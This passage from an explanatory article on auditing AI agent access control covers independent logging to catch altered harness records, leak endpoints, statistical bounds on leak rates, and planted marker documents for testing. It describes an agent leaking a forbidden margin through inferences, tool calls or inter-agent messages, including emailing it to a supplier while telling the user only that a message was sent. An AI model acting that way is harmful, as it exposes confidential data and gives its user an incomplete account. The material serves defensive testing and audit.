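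Reading the records carefully is a weak safeguard. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of intact ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of intact ones. Dai and colleagues got better results by keeping a second record outside the harness, at the points where the harness calls the model and acts on its environment. By comparing the two records in both directions, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 intact records. They had made those alterations themselves, but the comparison also revealed SWE-agent's gaps, which they had not planted.

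At Ana's company, the document store can keep the second record for documents if another team runs the store. Every read in the store's log should match an entry in the harness's log, and vice versa. For notes that the harness stores itself, the company can record the traffic between the harness and the model.

How the company words a claim affects whether these records can prove it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our assistant respects permissions" specifies none of these. The company could instead claim that "in October, no document closed to a sales employee under policy version 41 entered the context window of that employee's assistant", and check this against the harness's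 log and the store's.

One authenticated entry can contradict that claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records include every read. If the store's log for one afternoon is missing and nothing else shows a violation, Zhao would call the claim undecidable and name the missing log. Signatures and hash chains don't solve this, because the remaining entries are still valid when one is missing. The same objection applies to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which calls its audit records "complete by construction". They can be complete only for actions that pass through the architecture.

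### The log holds secrets too

If the log stores complete inputs, it will include a copy of the margin forecast whenever Ben asks about it. Even if the log leaves out the text, file names and queries can reveal that the company is thinking of ending a contract. *AgentLeak*, a benchmark by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), treats logs as one of seven channels through which agents leak data. It restricts what may enter the log even when an agent briefly needs the same information elsewhere.

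*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests logging fingerprints of inputs and outputs instead of their contents. An investigator who still has version 1 of the June email can use its fingerprint to confirm that the model received that exact text. But once the company deletes the email, nobody can reconstruct what the agent saw. Short texts are also easy to guess from a plain fingerprint. Someone who knows all of a sentence except the margin it reports could compute the fingerprint for each of the 1,000 possible values from 0.0% to 99.9% and find the match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this if the company keeps the key away from the log.

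*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes records that are "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy", with access and retention set by role. Ana could see what the assistant opened for her, while an auditor could see policy versions and decisions across the department. The company could keep complete inputs for a few weeks and let two or three investigators read them. The agent should have no access to the log, because it could otherwise retrieve the inventory from there.

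### Four endpoints, each with an opposite error

A test of access control needs four endpoints, which are the events it counts. For each endpoint, it should also count what the system wrongly withheld.

| Endpoint | Leak | Wrongful withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A search or file read returns forbidden text | It misses useful text that the user may read |
| Context | Forbidden text enters the context window | Permitted text that the answer needs stays out |
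| Answer | The answer discloses a forbidden fact | The assistant refuses a permitted question or omits a permitted fact |
| Action | The agent acts on text it may not use for that purpose | The software blocks a legitimate action |

A system can pass at one endpoint and fail at another. With post-filtering, the search returns forbidden text on almost every query, but the harness keeps it out of the context window. The assistant can disclose Calder's margin without any forbidden text in the window by working it out from permitted documents. It can also email the margin to a supplier and tell Ana only that it has sent the message. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) tests a similar case, in which private data leaves through the details of a tool call.

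In *AgentLeak*, dividing the work among several agents reduced the leak rate in final answers from 43.2% to 27.2%, so testing only the answers would have shown an improvement. But messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of cases. Across final answers, messages and shared memory, 68.9% of multi-agent runs leaked somewhere, and 41.7% of multi-agent runs leaked only through internal channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested models from 2024 and counted any private detail the task didn't need as a leak, even when it stayed among the company's own agents. The rates may be too high for a newer system or a looser policy, but the same gap between channels could exist in any system where agents exchange messages.

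Research papers often leave the endpoint unclear. Liu and colleagues sorted 118 studies of protection for retrieval systems by what their main measure counted. The seven groups were:

- copied wording
- leaked personal identifiers
- reconstruction of documents from stored data
- mathematical privacy bounds and similar indirect measures
- blocked access
- detection that someone had used a document collection
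- resistance to tampering, including correct attribution

Only 21 studies mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Another 26 measured blocked access, and 61 reported an attack success rate or a similar integrity score. The definition of a successful attack varied between studies and could mean a leaked identifier or a wrong answer. A vendor who reports that 2% of attacks succeeded should therefore explain what counted as success.

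The survey's own experiment shows how much the result depends on what is measured. The guard stopped all copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker could still recover 48.3% of the hidden facts in three queries, down from 60.0% without the guard. The number of queries mattered even more. With the guard in place, the attacker had recovered just 3.3% of the facts after one query and 5.0% after two, so a test with one question per document would have made the guard look nearly perfect.

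A test that measures leaks should also measure how often the assistant withholds permitted information, because an assistant that refuses every request never leaks. If a test has 900 forbidden questions and 100 permitted ones, that assistant also scores 90% for overall accuracy. The company should therefore report the two error rates separately, as the SAFE-Mem tests did for blocked attacks and recalled memories. In the survey's experiment, the guard changed 7.3% to 16.7% of answers to ordinary questions, depending on the model. One published defence reduced copying by discarding passages that matched the query too closely or too loosely, but the answer-quality score fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

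### How much a test with no leaks proves

If a system leaks on a share p of queries, the chance that n independent queries produce no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Queries without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day still possible at 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
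| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A test of 1,000 queries with no leaks can't rule out 300 leaks a day, though the true number may be zero. Even if the queries had been independent and typical of real use, Taheri's 500-query test would support an upper bound on the leak rate no lower than 0.6%, and Budigi and Sirigiri's 1,000 leak-free queries would support one no lower than 0.3%.

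Test queries are often not independent. If someone makes 1,000 queries by rewording 50 questions, and the rewordings all succeed or fail together, the test has only 50 independent cases and the bound is 5.8%.

The test can also miss leaks. On *AgentLeak*'s labelled examples, searching for exact planted markers gave no false alarms but found only 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18%. Adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93.4%, but the system also flagged 4.8% of clean passages, so a person would have to review the alerts. If a detector has an 8% chance of finding each leak, a clean result on 1,000 queries gives an upper bound on the leak rate of about 0.3% / 0.08 = 3.7%, or 3,700 leaks a day at 100,000 queries a day.

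The formula also works only if the test queries are a random sample of the queries the company wants to draw conclusions about. Adversarial queries aren't, because a tester writes them to break the system. Five leaks in 1,000 attacks don't imply that 0.5% of Ana's questions cause leaks, and the true figure could be far lower. An attack test with no leaks doesn't bound the leak rate in ordinary use either, since the attacks may all name finance files directly, while the fault appears when someone asks an innocent question about discounts. It also doesn't bound a real attacker's success rate, because an attacker who finds one working query can keep repeating it.

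The company needs to test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks, and should keep the results separate. To estimate the leak rate in ordinary use, it can rerun a random sample of logged questions with each user's current permissions. For attacks, it should let the testers adapt to each reply, then list the methods they tried and the faults they found. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, only 11 of the 118 studies allowed an attacker several queries with feedback, while 51 allowed a single query.

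### Planting markers

A marker document is an invented file that testers place where a particular user shouldn't be able to reach it. For example, they could save a forecast for a fictional customer, Tarn Hollow Bakery, in the finance folder. The forecast gives a margin of 23.7% and contains the code "quillon-58213", neither of which is likely to appear in an answer by chance.

1. **Plant one marker for each route.** The testers use different codes in the index, the shared folders, the preloaded files, the notes, the summaries and the old versions of documents. If a code turns up in Ana's context window, they know which copy leaked.
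2. **Confirm that the markers work.** They log in to a test account with Ben's rights and ask about the bakery. If the assistant can't find the marker for Ben, its failure to find it for Ana proves nothing.
3. **Ask with Ana's rights.** They ask directly, then indirectly ("which bakery earns us the most?"), and have the agent open the file by its path.
4. **Check all four endpoints.** An exact search for the code works well on retrieved text and the context window, which usually hold the original words. An answer may only mention that the bakery earns "almost a quarter", so a person or a model has to look for the fact itself.

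Liu and colleagues describe a case where the second step would have helped. Researchers tried to reconstruct clinical notes from stored vectors, but their attack scored only 0.009 on an unprotected system, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A low score after they added protection would have shown only that the attack was weak.

Testers should use a separate copy of the system where they can, so that a fictional margin never influences a real quote.

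### Paired users and changed rights

A paired test uses two accounts that are identical except that only one may read the forecast. The testers ask both accounts the same questions, several times each because agents vary between runs, and compare the context windows. Any text that only one account receives should be either text that both may read or text that requires the extra permission.

Testers can also use one account and compare its results before and after they change the forbidden document. If they change the bakery's margin in the forecast from 23.7% to 11.2%, the restricted account's context and answers should not change beyond the usual variation. If the assistant starts to recommend smaller discounts, information from the forecast is reaching it, perhaps through a summary that no longer contains the marker code.

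To test revocation, the testers give an account access to a marker, have the agent read it and save a note, and leave the session open. They then withdraw the access and ask for the marker again through every route: immediately, after 15 minutes and the next morning. The results show roughly how long each route keeps returning the marker, which the company can compare with its limits. Ben's account should keep its access throughout.

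A deletion test should include the search index. Liu and colleagues cite research in which attackers could reconstruct text from "deleted" vectors in HNSW indexes until the indexes were rebuilt.

The company should repeat the whole set of tests after each change to the model, harness or permission policy, because any such change can give the agent a new route to restricted content.

### What law and official guidance require

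Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as Zhao quotes it, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The duty applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. A discount assistant probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants may well be. Zhao criticizes Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim.

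Technical standards may eventually fill in these details. At the end of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. A draft on agent identity from the IETF, an internet standards body, has no legal force but requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. According to Zhao, these fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

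The cybersecurity centre at the US agency NIST wants logs that agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). The paper also recommends recording the matched rule and the chain of delegation at the time of each call. It warns that links from one piece of data to the next take the most resources to record and search.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions. This is harder than logging what the agent read. The harness can record that the discount policy was in the context window, but to find out how the policy affected the agent's decision, the company would have to trust the model's own explanation or rerun the task without the policy.

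### A checklist for judging a system

Someone who is buying or auditing an assistant can ask the people who run it to do the following:

1. Show one complete input to the model and identify the source of every piece of stored text in it.
2. Choose an answer from last month and name the person and rule behind each item the agent read.
3. Name the record, outside the harness's control, that would reveal a missing log entry.
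4. State which endpoint their leak rate counts, and give the rates for the other three.
5. Give the share of permitted requests that the system wrongly refused in the same test.
6. State how many independent queries they ran, how they chose them, and what share of known leaks their detector finds.
7. Retrieve a marker with an authorised account, then try every route with an unauthorised one.
8. Withdraw a permission while the evaluator watches, and time how long each route stays open.
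9. List everyone who can read the log, and explain how a deletion request reaches it.
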